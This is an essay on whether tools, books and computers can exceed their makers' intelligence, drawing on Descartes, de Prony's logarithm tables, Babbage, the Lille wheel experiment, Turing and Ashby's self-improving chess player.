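# Can a made thing be more intelligent than its maker? Intelligence in tools, books and computers

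## What it would mean for a product to have more intelligence than its maker

People put the results of their thinking into tools, books and programs, and later people build on them. On one view, intelligence can accumulate this way until a product has more of it than any of the people who contributed. The opposing view is that nothing can have more intelligence than whatever produced it, so a clever machine only reproduces the intelligence of its designers. The dispute concerns human beings as well as machines, because human ancestry, if biologists are right, runs back to causes with no intelligence.

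A calculus textbook is one example. In the third century BC, Archimedes found the area of a segment of a parabola by long and ingenious geometry. As far as his surviving works show, he could not solve the matching problem for the hyperbola, which mathematicians solved only in the seventeenth century. A student with the textbook can do both in a few lines. The book's rule for a curve y = xⁿ is to raise the exponent by one and divide by the new exponent, so the area under y = x² from 0 to 1 is 1/3. The rule fails for the hyperbola y = 1/x, because the exponent is −1 and the student would have to divide by zero. The book has a separate entry for this case, which gives the area from 1 to t as the natural logarithm of t. The student with the book can do something Archimedes could not, though nobody would conclude that the student is the better mathematician. This raises the question of whose intelligence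 is at work.

### The chain argument

The textbook case generalises into what can be called the chain argument:

1. Objects can store the results of intelligence.
2. A later maker can use what an object stores, and can add to it.
3. The additions need not be lost.
4. So the last product may hold more than any one maker had.

In this report, a maker is an agent who designs or builds something on purpose. Makers pass on stored intelligence, which is solutions that someone has already found, available in an object to people who could not have found them. The British psychologist Richard Gregory (1923–2010), who wrote *Mind in Science*, called this "potential intelligence".

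If three makers each find ten solutions, with no overlap, and write them in the same book, the book contains thirty, though no maker found more than ten. In general, the book contains every solution its makers found, which is more than any one maker found unless one of them found everything the others did.

But if the third maker reads the book and learns all of it, she has thirty solutions too, and the book does not exceed her. So the argument works only if makers use stored results without learning them all, as the student uses the logarithm entry without being able to prove it. This is common, but the premises don't guarantee it.

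They also assume that the makers are good enough to add anything. The Technium's *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, an undated essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, gives the example of a frog, which has some intelligence but not enough to invent even a program that could guide a frog-like head to catch flies. Kelly suspects that a mind must reach some threshold before it can make a mind better than itself. The chain argument doesn't establish where that threshold is or that a chain which has begun to grow will keep growing, and its conclusion is qualified with "may".

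An encyclopedia contains more facts than any of its contributors knew, but few people would call it more intelligent than they were. Concluding that a product is more intelligent than its maker because it holds more information therefore requires a further claim about what intelligence is.

### The conservation principle

The opposing view, called the conservation principle, is that nothing can have more intelligence than whatever produced it. This view has strong intuitive appeal. Puppets can't breathe and statues don't reproduce, as The Technium observes, and most things that people make in their own image are lesser versions of it. If a product did exceed its maker, where would the extra intelligence have come from?

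Its classic form is a more general rule about causes. In the Third Meditation (1641), Descartes held it to be obvious that an effect can never have more reality than its "efficient and total cause". An efficient cause is the thing that brings something about, which is what most people now mean by "cause". He argued that an effect can get its reality only from its cause, and that a cause can't give reality it doesn't have, so any surplus in the effect would have come from nothing. He used the rule in a proof that God exists. He found in his mind the idea of an infinite and perfect being, judged that a finite mind could not have supplied what that idea represents, and concluded that such a being must have put it there.

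"Reality" in this rule means a thing's rank in Descartes's ordering of what depends on what, not its intelligence. God is at the top, followed by created substances and then the modes of those substances, such as the shape of a stone or a passing thought. A genius, a fool and a stone are all created substances, so they have the same rank. The rule alone therefore does not forbid a dull maker from producing a clever product. To reach the conservation principle, one must add that intelligence is a perfection that comes in amounts and that an effect can receive only from something that already has it. Descartes went part of the way by arguing that, since he was a thinking thing, whatever had ultimately caused him must be a thinking thing too. That would rule out a mind that came from mindless causes, but not one that came from a slower mind.

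### How much turns on "total"

Descartes wrote to his friend Marin Mersenne on 31 December 1640 that he had added the words "efficient and total" on purpose, because the sun and the rain are not the total cause of the animals they generate (*Correspondence*). The remark makes sense given the biology of the time, which allowed that flies could arise from warmth, water and earth without parents.

The second set of objections to the *Meditations*, mostly written by Mersenne, again used flies and plants to challenge the rule that an effect can have nothing its cause lacked. It argued that flies and plants have life, which is nobler than mere bodily existence, while the sun, rain and earth that produce them do not. Descartes replied that animals have no reason, so any perfection they have is one that lifeless bodies have too. If animals do have something more, he wrote, they must have got it from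 elsewhere, and sun, rain and earth are not adequate causes of them. He added that failing to find the missing cause is not a good reason to doubt the rule. *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies* (Caterus, Descartes and Mersenne, 2006) contains both the objection and the answer.

Whenever an effect exceeds the causes on the list, Descartes concludes that the list is incomplete, so no example could count against his rule. The rule also tells us very little about makers, because a maker is almost never the total cause of what he makes. The textbook draws on Archimedes, the seventeenth-century mathematicians and whoever wrote the exercises, and it may exceed each of them without exceeding all its sources together. If "whatever produced it" means the total cause, the conservation principle and the chain argument can both be true. They conflict only when someone applies the principle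 to a single maker.

Descartes considered whether several partial causes could together have produced his idea of God, each supplying the idea of a different perfection. He rejected this because God's unity is itself one of the perfections and could not have come in pieces. That reason is particular to God, but a defender of the conservation principle could try to extend it by saying that an intelligence is also a unity, more than a collection of solutions, and that no number of contributions adds up to an intelligence. This objection to the chain argument is more interesting than the principle alone, because it grants that stored solutions accumulate but denies that they amount to a mind.

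The rule allows a second exception because a cause can "contain" its effect in more than one sense. Descartes allowed two: a cause may have the feature itself, or it may have it in some higher form, as God could cause the idea of a triangle without being triangular. He applied this to machines when he answered Caterus and colleagues. A person's idea of a very intricate machine might get its intricacy from a real machine he has seen, from a wide knowledge of mechanics, or from an intelligence subtle enough to invent the design with no previous knowledge. Descartes held that in each case the cause must already contain all the intricacy. This is plain enough for a machine the person has seen, but it is true of the inventor only if a power to invent things counts as already containing everything it will invent. Someone who accepts that can accept the rule too, but will hardly be surprised when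 products are cleverer than anything their makers had actually thought of.

Widening the cause still leaves a question open. A source is anything that contributes to what a system can do, including makers, data, the environment, chance and computation. Some of these have no intelligence. If a product exceeded all its makers together because chance or computation had contributed the rest, the conservation principle would be hard to defend even with the word "total" in it, unless those sources had contributed intelligence of some kind. William Paley's argument from a watch to a watchmaker, a later case, depends on a similar demand for an intelligent source.

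### Four questions in one slogan

"The product is more intelligent than its maker" can mean several things, partly because "intelligence" has two ordinary uses. In one, a system is intelligent to the degree that it performs well at tasks that call for intelligence. The philosopher Pavese, in *Intelligence Socialism*, calls it a plausible assumption that skilful behaviour is a visible manifestation of intelligence. In the other, intelligence is the possession of thought or reason, and performance is at best evidence of it. Descartes kept the two apart. Looking from his window, he noted that he saw only hats and cloaks, which might cover machines driven by springs, and that he relied on judgment alone to conclude that there were people underneath. His answer about flies relies on the same separation. A fly moves in ways that rain does not, but he held that it has no reason, so its flying is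 not the sort of advantage that would count against his rule.

The first question is whether the product performs the task better than its maker. Often it does. Kelly's example is the pocket calculator, which is thousands of times better at arithmetic than the children who use it, and better than the engineers who designed it too. A believer in the conservation principle can accept this and still say that arithmetic done by a circuit isn't thought.

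A product may also store more solutions than its maker, which is different from performing better. A thick book of tables stores a great many solutions but performs no computation, while a short program may store hardly any and compute them on demand.

The intelligence a product displays may belong to someone else. A candidate in an oral examination could wear a hidden earpiece through which a professor supplies every answer. The candidate would perform brilliantly, but the intelligence would be the professor's. Derived intelligence, as in this case, appears in a system's performance, but the system owes it to whoever supplied its answers or its design. Own intelligence belongs to the system itself, whatever caused the system to exist. A daughter whose parents taught her to reason owes her ability to them, but nobody thinks her reasoning is theirs, so having a cause, even an intelligent one,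 can't be enough to make intelligence derived. It is harder to say what is enough, because a machine's design seems in some ways like the earpiece and in other ways like an upbringing. A parallel dispute concerns intentionality, the property that beliefs and sentences have of being about something. Intentionality is derived if it depends on someone else's interpretation or purposes, and original if it doesn't. This distinction comes up again with the rule book and the survival robot.

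A final question is whether the product understands anything. Understanding is grasping why what one does works, or what it means, whereas competence is only doing a task well. The calculus student can be competent without understanding. She may apply the exponent rule correctly a hundred times, and copy the logarithm entry for the hyperbola, without knowing why the rule fails at −1 or why the answer there is a logarithm. Her marks would not show this until somebody set her a problem the book did not cover. She may also have worked out her methods by trial and error, in which case her competence would be her own even though she lacked understanding. Whether a product understands is therefore a separate question from whether its intelligence is derived.

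### More than whom?

Each of these questions also needs something to compare the product with, and there are three candidates:

- one maker, usually the last or the best;
- all the makers in the chain, taken together;
- all the sources, including those that are not makers.

The textbook holds more solutions than any single contributor knew. It probably does not hold more than all of them knew together, since they also knew about failed attempts and rules of thumb that never reached print. A printout of the first ten thousand digits of π, however, holds more solutions than all the makers in its history knew together. A programmer can write a few lines that compute the digits without knowing the ten-thousandth, and no one had worked out that digit before a computer printed it.

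It is less clear whether the machine exceeds all its sources. The formula determined the digit in advance, but nobody could get it from the formula without doing the steps, which the machine did.

One way to track what each source contributed is to measure selection, the picking of workable options from a range of possibilities. Selection is measured in bits, one for each halving of the range. Finding the one combination out of 1,024 that opens a lock takes ten bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. If a locksmith's hint narrows the range to 64, the hint supplies four bits, and trying the 64 in turn supplies the other six. The lock opens even though the locksmith never knew the combination. The contributions add up to ten bits with no surplus, much as one would expect from the conservation principle, but six of them came from trial, which takes no insight. Counting bits can't settle whether that kind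 of selection is intelligence.

The nine cases that follow, from logarithm tables to AI systems that help design their successors, differ in whether the product's performance comes from stored results, search, practice, looked-up answers, natural selection, accident or a great mass of human writing. We can therefore use each case to test a different step of the chain argument or the conservation principle. Philosophers devised several of them to separate performance, ownership and understanding.

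## Logarithm tables and a wheel experiment: skill built up without understanding

Before electronic calculators, people multiplied large numbers using tables of logarithms, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. To multiply 37 by 54, a navigator looks up their logarithms, 1.5682 and 1.7324, and adds them to get 3.3006. The table lists 3.3006 as the logarithm of 1998, which is the answer. The navigator doesn't need to know how anyone calculated the entries. As Peaucelle (2012) notes, such tables simplify work by reusing calculations others have already done, so they are a very pure case of stored intelligence.

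In the 1790s the French government commissioned the largest set of logarithm tables anyone had attempted. The best-known account is *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, an address that Gaspard de Prony, the engineer who directed the work, gave to the French Academy of Sciences in 1824. The new metric system allowed only decimal subdivisions, even for the right angle, so the old trigonometric tables, which divided it into 90 degrees, became useless. The government also wanted logarithms of the whole numbers up to 200,000, to at least 14 decimal places. De Prony calculated that he would not live long enough to finish using earlier table-makers' methods, even if he improved them.

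### From a pin factory to a calculating office

De Prony said he found the solution in a second-hand bookshop, where he opened a copy of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) at random and came upon the passage about making pins. Smith claimed that ten workers who divide the steps among themselves can make more than 48,000 pins in a day, while an untrained person working alone might not make even one. De Prony decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way.

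The story may have been embellished in retelling. The chapter he said he opened "at random" is the first in the book, and his earlier report on the tables, from 1801, doesn't mention Smith. Smith's chapter contains no mathematics, so if it did help, it did so by supplying a way of organising people. The chain argument allows for contributions of that sort as well as for theorems.

De Prony divided his staff into three sections. In the first, four or five mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas and calculated a few fundamental numbers. In the second, seven or eight experienced calculators turned the formulas into starting numbers and wrote these along the top row of large sheets with a hundred lines each. The third section filled in the other ninety-nine lines. Its members needed only to write legibly, add and subtract, and de Prony recalled that nearly all of them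 had no theoretical notion of what they were doing. Each performed 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day.

He put the third section at seventy or eighty people, which is probably too many. The office's payroll for late 1795 lists eighteen computers and checkers ("computer" was then the name of a job), and the number working on the tables may never have passed twenty-five. The daily rate is easier to believe. One of the computers, Louis Saget, asked for a raise in 1795 on the grounds that he produced 200 logarithms a day, and he got it. At five additions per logarithm, that comes to 1,000 additions a day.

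The finished tables contained about 2.3 million numbers. According to de Prony, the formulas supplied at most 1 percent of them directly, and the workers obtained the rest by adding and subtracting. He also reported that the sheets with the fewest errors tended to come from the people "who had the most limited intelligence". He gave no counts, so this is only his impression, and he was proud of his system. But he could be right, since the task left no room for ingenuity and a bored mathematician might well have made more mistakes.

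### How addition can do the work of a formula

The technique behind the sheets is the method of differences. It is easiest to see with a formula simpler than a logarithm, such as x² + x + 41:

| x | Value | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | | |
| 1 | 43 | 2 | |
| 2 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 8 | 2 |

Each first difference is the gap between a value and the one above it, and each second difference is the gap between two consecutive first differences. The second difference is always 2, because going from x to x + 1 raises the value by 2x + 2, and that amount grows by 2 at every step.

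To continue the table, a worker adds 2 to the last first difference, giving 10, and then adds 10 to 61, giving 71. The next value is 71 + 12 = 83. Substituting 5 and 6 into the formula gives the same answers, but the worker never has to square anything or even know that there is a formula. The same method works for any polynomial. If the highest power is x³, the third differences are constant, if it is x⁴, the fourth differences are, and so on. Each increase in the highest power adds one more addition per line.

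This formula gives a prime number, one divisible only by 1 and itself, for every whole number x from 0 to 39. A worker who only added could therefore write down forty primes in a row without having heard of primes. The next number would be 1681, which is 41 × 41. The worker would have no reason to pause there, but a mathematician can predict that this number won't be prime, because x² + x + 41 is the same as x(x + 1) + 41, and when x is 40 both parts are multiples of 41.

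Logarithms are harder, because they are not polynomials and their differences never become exactly constant, though they come close over a short stretch. To seven decimal places, the logarithms of 100, 101 and 102 are 2.0000000, 2.0043214 and 2.0086002. The first differences are 0.0043214 and 0.0042788, so the second difference is −0.0000426. A worker who treats the second difference as constant gets 2.0128364 for the logarithm of 103, when the true value is 2.0128372. The error is tiny at first but keeps growing, and by 110 the worker has 2.041297 instead of 2.041393.

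The worker makes no arithmetic mistakes, so a second worker who repeated the calculation would get the same wrong number. To avoid the error, someone has to know how many orders of difference to keep, how many decimals to carry and how soon to start again from a freshly calculated value. In the French office, the first two sections made these decisions, and the third could produce correct logarithms because people in those sections understood when its procedure would start giving wrong ones.

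### Babbage replaces the third section

A machine may be able to do a job that requires only repeated addition. In a letter of 1822, the English mathematician Charles Babbage described a small "difference engine" he had built for tables whose second differences are constant. He tried it on x² + x + 41. A friend who copied down the results kept ahead of the machine at first, but once the values reached four digits, the machine was at least as fast as he could write. In another trial it produced thirty values, or 82 digits, in two and a half minutes.

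Babbage then worked out how much labour a full-sized engine would have saved the French. It would have replaced the whole third section and, if it also set its results in type, the people who copied them. The second section would have had less to do, since a machine does not tire and could run three or four times as far between fresh starting values. He thought one or two people could do the work of the first section, because the formulas were now "investigated and published". Altogether, by his reckoning, twelve people could replace ninety-six. Most of the saving came from machinery, but the saving in the first section came from the mathematicians of the 1790s, whose work did not have to be repeated. In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), Babbage argued more generally that dividing up a task, mental or mechanical, lets an employer buy exactly as much skill as each part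 needs.

Passing on results also passes on mistakes. Babbage said that a friend had corrected more than five hundred errors in a respected set of French tables of the sun and moon, and that the two of them found another when they opened the book. He pointed out that such errors are especially dangerous because people working independently from the same tables will agree on a wrong answer. A reader who could derive the entries might catch the mistake, but tables are meant to spare readers that work.

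Babbage never finished a full-sized difference engine, but the small one is still a useful test of the chain argument, because the French workers it took over from had worked without understanding, so no understanding was lost in the change. The machine was faster than Babbage and probably more accurate. However, he could have worked out by hand any value it produced, and he knew why the method worked. A believer in the conservation principle would not be troubled by this example, and might quote Ada Lovelace's remark that Babbage's more ambitious later machine had no pretensions to originate anything.

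### Potential and kinetic intelligence

Gregory, whose term "potential intelligence" the chain argument borrows, thought objects deserve some of the credit. His usual example was a pair of scissors. Somebody once solved the problem of cutting cloth cleanly, and the solution is now in the shape of the blades and the position of the pivot. A child who picks up the scissors can cut well straight away, though she could not have invented them. Gregory thought scissors are a result of intelligence and also give intelligence to whoever uses them, by making a clever action easy.

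He contrasted this with "kinetic intelligence", the work of finding a solution that is not already at hand. Most tasks need some of both. The navigator who multiplies 37 by 54 gets the logarithms from the table, but he has to recognise that the problem calls for multiplication, read the right column and notice if the answer is absurd. The more the table supplies, the less he has to work out. When kinetic intelligence succeeds, it also produces solutions that somebody can store. Gregory described this mutual dependence in the title of a chapter he published in 1987, "Intelligence based on knowledge – knowledge based on intelligence".

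The names come from physics, where a raised weight has potential energy that becomes kinetic energy when it falls. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because a fallen weight must be lifted again and can't release more energy than someone spent lifting it. A logarithm table loses nothing when a navigator uses it, and a printer can make a thousand copies for a thousand navigators to use at once. If stored solutions are a kind of intelligence, they don't obey anything like the conservation of energy, so the metaphor doesn't support the conservation principle.

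Gregory's word "potential" suggests caution about calling the table itself intelligent, since something potentially intelligent need not be intelligent yet. A table on a shelf solves no problems, and it is useless to someone who has never heard of logarithms. De Prony's seventeen manuscript volumes are also useless if nobody visits the Paris Observatory to read them. (The government's printing contract fell through when its paper money collapsed, so for decades the volumes were used mainly to check other people's tables.) It seems better to say that the table stores the results of intelligence, and that a person who can read it can do more with the intelligence she has.

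A printed table differs even from a sleeping person who has memorised it. Neither is solving problems, though we usually still call the sleeper intelligent. She can wake up and apply what she knows, recognise a case it doesn't fit, and learn more, whereas the table has no abilities that are merely switched off.

### The person with the tool

Another way to assign the credit is to give it to the person and the tool together. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has suggested something like this, treating the brain and its equipment as one cognitive system. Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the view its most famous example in 1998. Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, writes useful facts in a notebook that he always carries and consults as readily as other people consult their memories. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believes the museum address in his notebook even before he looks it up.

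If that is right, the navigator and his table might form a single system that knows the logarithm of 37. The argument is that the table plays the same role as memory. If the navigator had memorised the table, we would say he knew the logarithm. The only difference is that the information is on paper instead of in his head, and it is hard to see why that should matter if he can retrieve it just as reliably.

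The reply is that helping someone think is different from being part of the thinking. A microscope forms an image that an eye can use, but nobody concludes that the microscope sees. Similarly, a slide rule or a table can make reasoning faster and more reliable while the person using it does all the reasoning. Critics of the wider view can add that the marks in the table are about numbers only because people read them that way, so their intentionality is derived. Defenders can answer that the individual parts of a brain don't understand logarithms either, yet the whole brain can.

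We can see how this view would affect the chain argument without settling whether it is right. It would make some products look cleverer, because a navigator with a table can do things he can't do without one. But if the navigator can count the table as part of himself, the mathematician who compiled it can count her own tables, notes and assistants, and it is unfair to compare an equipped user with an unequipped maker. The view therefore raises the performance of both sides, and it may even make it harder for a product to exceed its maker.

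On this view, the system that computed the logarithms would be de Prony's whole office, with its mathematicians, sheets and adders. One could say that this system understood logarithms, since some of its members did. But joining it did not give Louis Saget any better understanding of what he was doing.

### A wheel that improves while its makers do not

In the French office, somebody at the top understood the method. In an experiment at the Catholic University of Lille, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested whether a chain could do without such people. They were studying cumulative culture, the process by which people inherit tools and techniques, improve them, and pass them on so that the improvements add up over generations.

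The four researchers wanted to test two explanations of how humans came to have such good tools. On the "cognitive niche" hypothesis, we have good tools because evolution made us unusually good at working out causes and planning. The "cultural niche" hypothesis gives more weight to cultural inheritance. A good bow involves so many interacting choices of wood, shape and string that perhaps no single person could reason it out. On this view, people kept and copied small changes that happened to help, often without knowing why.

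The experimenters built a wheel with four spokes and set it at the top of a sloping track about a metre long. Each spoke had a weight that could sit in any of twelve positions, so there were 12⁴, or 20,736, possible wheels. French university students had five attempts each to make the wheel go down as fast as possible. They worked in chains of five. Every student after the first saw the last two wheels the previous student had tried, along with their speeds, and earned more money if the next student did well too. There were 14 chains of this type.

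The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia, which is how hard it is to set spinning, and on the position of its centre of mass. Placing the weights close to the axle lowers the moment of inertia. Moving the top and right-hand weights outward shifts the centre of mass, which gives the wheel a better start. But moving any weight outward also makes the wheel harder to spin, so the fastest wheel is a compromise between the two effects.

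After their five attempts, the students took a test of understanding. They saw ten pairs of wheels and had to say which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. The wheels differed in moment of inertia in five pairs and in centre of mass in the other five.

The wheels got faster along the chain. On their last attempt, students in the first position averaged 123.6 metres an hour, and students in the fifth averaged 145.7. The best possible speed was about 154. The average score on the test barely changed, from 4.60 out of ten to 4.47. Guessing would give a score of about 3.3, so the students knew something about wheels, but the fifth student in a chain seemed to know no more than the first.

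### When students could pass on their theories

In a second set of 14 chains, each student could also write a short explanation for the next, completing the sentence "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". A good explanation might have saved the next student several failed attempts.

The wheels in these chains improved at about the same rate as before. With only 14 chains of each kind, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the content of the inherited theories may explain why there was no large one. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about inertia, 17 one about the centre of mass, and only 6 one that covered both. The other 18 received something irrelevant.

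The half-right theories narrowed what students tried. Those who had read that the weights should be near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they rarely saw what an unbalanced wheel could do. They did better than students with no theory on the questions about inertia and worse on those about the centre of mass. Students with a theory about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern. Average understanding rose slightly along these chains compared with the others.

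De Prony's office did not have this problem. His workers received instructions from people who had the right theory and had no chance to replace the instructions with a partial theory of their own, while the students inherited explanations from people who were guessing.

### How much understanding the students brought with them

The strongest doubts about the experiment concern whether the students really lacked understanding. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, a researcher named Morin objected that an imperfect understanding of causes is still some understanding, and that learners "do not tinker at random". He pointed out that the students avoided moving the weights in ways that would have hurt both the wheel's start and its speed.

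The numbers support him, since a chain of five students made 25 attempts in total, about one for every 830 possible wheels. The students mostly left the centre of mass in the middle of the wheel or moved it up and to the right, where it helps, so they started with a rough sense of what might work. The experimenters accepted that these intuitions sped up the improvement. According to Scientific American, they also accepted that the cognitive and cultural explanations are probably ends of a continuum, though Boyd still thought the evidence leaned towards the cultural one.

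The psychologist François Osiurak and his collaborators have a more developed version of the objection. In *Looking for Intoolligence*, published the year before the wheel study, Osiurak and Heinke (2018) argued that using, choosing and making tools all depend on "technical reasoning", an ability to reason about the physical properties of objects. Some of their evidence comes from people with damage to the left side of the brain, who may try to hammer a nail with a fork. These patients may also fail at mechanical puzzles with tools they have never seen, for example by choosing a stick that is too short or too floppy to reach an object in a box. If they had only forgotten how to handle familiar tools, they should not have the same trouble with new ones.

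On this view, a person who picks a glass to catch water from a leaking roof has solved a small engineering problem, even though she made nothing. A student who slides a weight outward because it "ought to pull the wheel round" has done something similar. Osiurak and Heinke allow exceptions. Nobody has to reason about electricity to use a light switch, and people who choose the right knife for a job usually can't work steel. Their evidence shows that technical reasoning matters for what individuals do with tools, but a chain of such individuals could still produce a tool that none of them could explain.

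In 2021, a group led by Osiurak published a more direct challenge, a partial replication of the wheel experiment in which understanding did increase as the wheel improved. This makes the 2019 study's central finding, that a wheel can get much better while understanding stays the same, less secure. But the replication doesn't show that understanding caused the improvement. Students may instead have gained understanding by inheriting better wheels and watching them roll.

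The experiment also can't show that a chain outperforms a single person, because nobody in Lille gave one student all 25 attempts to see whether she would have done just as well. The CNRS, France's national research organisation, said the experiment illustrates how copying makes possible technologies that no individual could have invented alone. That may be true of bows and kayaks, but a physicist could have worked out a good wheel on paper.

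The experiment does show where an improvement can come from when the people making it have only a rough idea of what they are doing. The students proposed wheels, timed runs down the track separated the fast ones from the slow ones, and the next student started from the results. A large part of the selection therefore came from the track and the clock, which have no intelligence. The wheels kept getting faster, even though the students' intuitions were there from the first student. This weakens the reply, which a defender of the conservation principle can still make, that those intuitions supplied the intelligence.

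The fifth student's wheel still depended on the conditions of the test. If the experimenters had started it a quarter turn clockwise, with the top weight now at the right and the right weight now at the bottom, it would have lost much of its advantage. Someone who knew why the design had worked would have moved the weights to the spokes now at the top and right, while someone who had only copied it might have had to go back to trial and error.

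## Chess and draughts programs that outplay their designers

In 1843 Ada Lovelace, a mathematician who knew Babbage well, wrote that his later machine, the Analytical Engine, could not originate anything. Babbage designed this programmable machine but never finished it. Lovelace added that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She expected new discoveries to come from the people who would have to rework mathematics into a form the engine could use.

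Her second remark is easy to read too strongly, because a person can know how to order a calculation without knowing its result. A programmer can write a program that prints ten thousand digits of π without knowing the digits. A later defence of Lovelace, The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine*, holds that a computer can't think and is valuable for that reason, because it "preserves our thoughts in executable form". This is close to Gregory's idea of stored intelligence, but it leaves out what happens when the thoughts are executed.

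Alan Turing answered Lovelace in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), where he proposed testing machines by whether their conversation could pass for a person's. He pointed out that she had no evidence that the engine could learn, but that this was not evidence that no machine could. He then asked who can be certain that his own original work did not simply grow from a seed his teachers planted. People may not be original either if originality means owing nothing to others.

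Another form of the objection is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines surprised him often, mostly because he had done his own calculations hastily or not at all. He expected critics to credit the surprise to a creative act of his own rather than to the machine. He also thought they wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact knows all its consequences at once, which would leave nothing to admire in working them out.

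At the end of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Alan Turing suggested building a machine like a child's mind and educating it with rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it. He also recommended including a random element, and illustrated its use with the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The answer is 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. One can try each number in order from 51, or pick numbers at random until one works. Picking at random may mean trying the same number twice, but it avoids the risk of starting a systematic search in a long stretch that contains no solutions.

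### Ashby's chess player

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who became one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, put the question more directly in 1952. His paper was called "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?", and he answered yes. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A designer who writes rules for choosing moves puts into them the best he knows about chess. The rules exclude bad moves, but they also exclude good moves that he does not recognise as good.
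2. To find those moves, the machine needs a source of moves that does not depend on his judgment. A random source will propose them sooner or later, along with a great many terrible ones.
3. The machine plays games, keeps what tends to lead to wins and drops what tends to lead to losses. The designer has to tell it what counts as winning, but he doesn't have to recognise a good move.
4. After enough games, the machine may play better than any rules he could have written.

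The machine also needs to start with a better method than random play. If it chose every move at random, it would lose every game against a competent opponent, so the results could not be used to tell better moves from worse ones. Making small random changes to a player that already wins occasionally would work much better.

An editor's introduction in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter collecting several of Ashby's papers, connects the argument with the old proof of God's existence from design in nature, which assumes that a machine can't show more design than its designer put in. Ashby thought it could, if the designer arranged for it to use information from its own experience. The true designer is then the person together with the environment. Descartes could have accepted this, since the environment is simply another cause, but the builder no longer limits how much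 design the machine can show.

### Bigelow's objection

Ashby defended his chess player at one of the Macy conferences, where engineers, psychologists and anthropologists discussed cybernetics. Julian Bigelow, the engineer who had worked with John von Neumann on the computer at Princeton, objected that randomness adds no information.

He was right about the random source. Dice contain no information about chess, and a machine that followed them without any test would play very badly. But Ashby's argument also includes the results of the games, which do carry information about which ways of playing are good.

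Suppose a designer leaves ten yes-or-no settings undecided, so finding the best version of his program takes ten bits of information. A win or a loss supplies at most one bit, so at least ten games are needed. In practice it would take far more, because the weaker version sometimes wins. If the better of two versions wins only 60 games in 100, each result supplies at most about 0.03 bits, and ten bits would take at least about 340 games. If dice are used to choose which versions to try, the ten bits still come from the results of the games.

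Bigelow could still have asked how this information got into the games. If the opponent is a strong human player, some of it comes from the opponent's knowledge, and the opponent is in effect teaching the machine. If the machine plays against a copy of itself, it has no teacher, and who wins depends on the rules of chess, the program and the dice. A critic could say that these contained the answer from the start, as a formula for π contains its digits, but nobody knew the answer until the machine played the games. The reply to Bigelow therefore works for self-play only if computation counts as a contribution. This matters even more for later programs that learn by self-play from the rules alone.

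### The stoker and the telephone directory

Ashby developed the idea in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956). He declined to ask what intelligence "really" is. He wrote that people have problems and want answers, and that finding an answer always means selecting it from a range of possibilities.

Ashby thought that producing the possibilities was the easy part. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has thirteen symbols. If each could have been any of fifty signs, picking out the equation takes about 73 bits. Ashby calculated that if we read the left and right turns of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air as a code, the equation appears more than a hundred thousand times a second. A child who doodles may write it too, but will just as readily write that the sum is 2. As the child learns mathematics, according to Ashby, he becomes "not more but less productive". Ashby gave the random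 source hardly any credit, so Bigelow's objection is less damaging than it first seems.

Ashby then answered the objection that a device can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than the designer can. He compared the critic who says this to a medieval engineer who is sure that no machine can amplify a man's power, because a lever or pulley never gives out more work than the man puts in. Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory running without violating the conservation of energy, because the burning coal drives the machinery. In the same way, a designer might use a small amount of selection to start a process that does much more selection.

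Ashby's simplest example is a garden sieve. A gardener who chooses one of four sieves makes a two-bit choice. If he then shakes a thousand lumps of soil and stone in it, the sieve can make up to a thousand one-bit selections without him looking at any of the lumps.

Ashby also gave the example of a man who needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000, which is a 15.6-bit selection because 2 to the power 15.6 is about 50,000. Ashby concluded that some amplification had occurred.

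This example is less convincing than the sieve. Before the man hesitated between Brown and Green, something had already narrowed 50,000 subscribers to two, perhaps only a neighbour's recommendation years before. That takes 14.6 bits, and his final choice brings the total to 15.6. The secretary only uses the directory to turn a name into a number, which requires no judgment about plumbers. The gardener's choice of sieve, by contrast, contains no information about which lumps are large, and the sieve gets that from the lumps.

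The designer decides what the device will look for, as the critic says, but he may be unable to find it himself. Ashby imagined asking a machine for a way of organising society that would keep unemployment below 100,000, violent crimes below ten a week and every family's income above £500 a year. A designer could easily list these requirements but would find it very hard to work out how to meet them.

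Ashby had already built a device that worked like this on a much smaller scale. His homeostat consisted of four connected electrical boxes, each with a needle that was supposed to stay near the centre. When the needles strayed, the homeostat changed its internal settings until they settled. It drew on about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, and Ashby had not worked out in advance which ones would succeed.

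The editor's introduction concludes that a machine can easily show more intelligence than its designer, "to the extent that" intelligence is selection. A defender of the conservation principle can deny that intelligence is selection, because a sieve selects stones very well and few people would call it intelligent.

### The time a search takes

A machine that can find the answer in principle may still take far too long. Suppose an answer has n parts and each part has k possible values. A machine that can only test complete answers may have to try all kⁿ of them, but if it can test each part separately, it needs at most k × n trials. For example, a lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, but a burglar who hears a click when a dial is right needs at most 30 trials.

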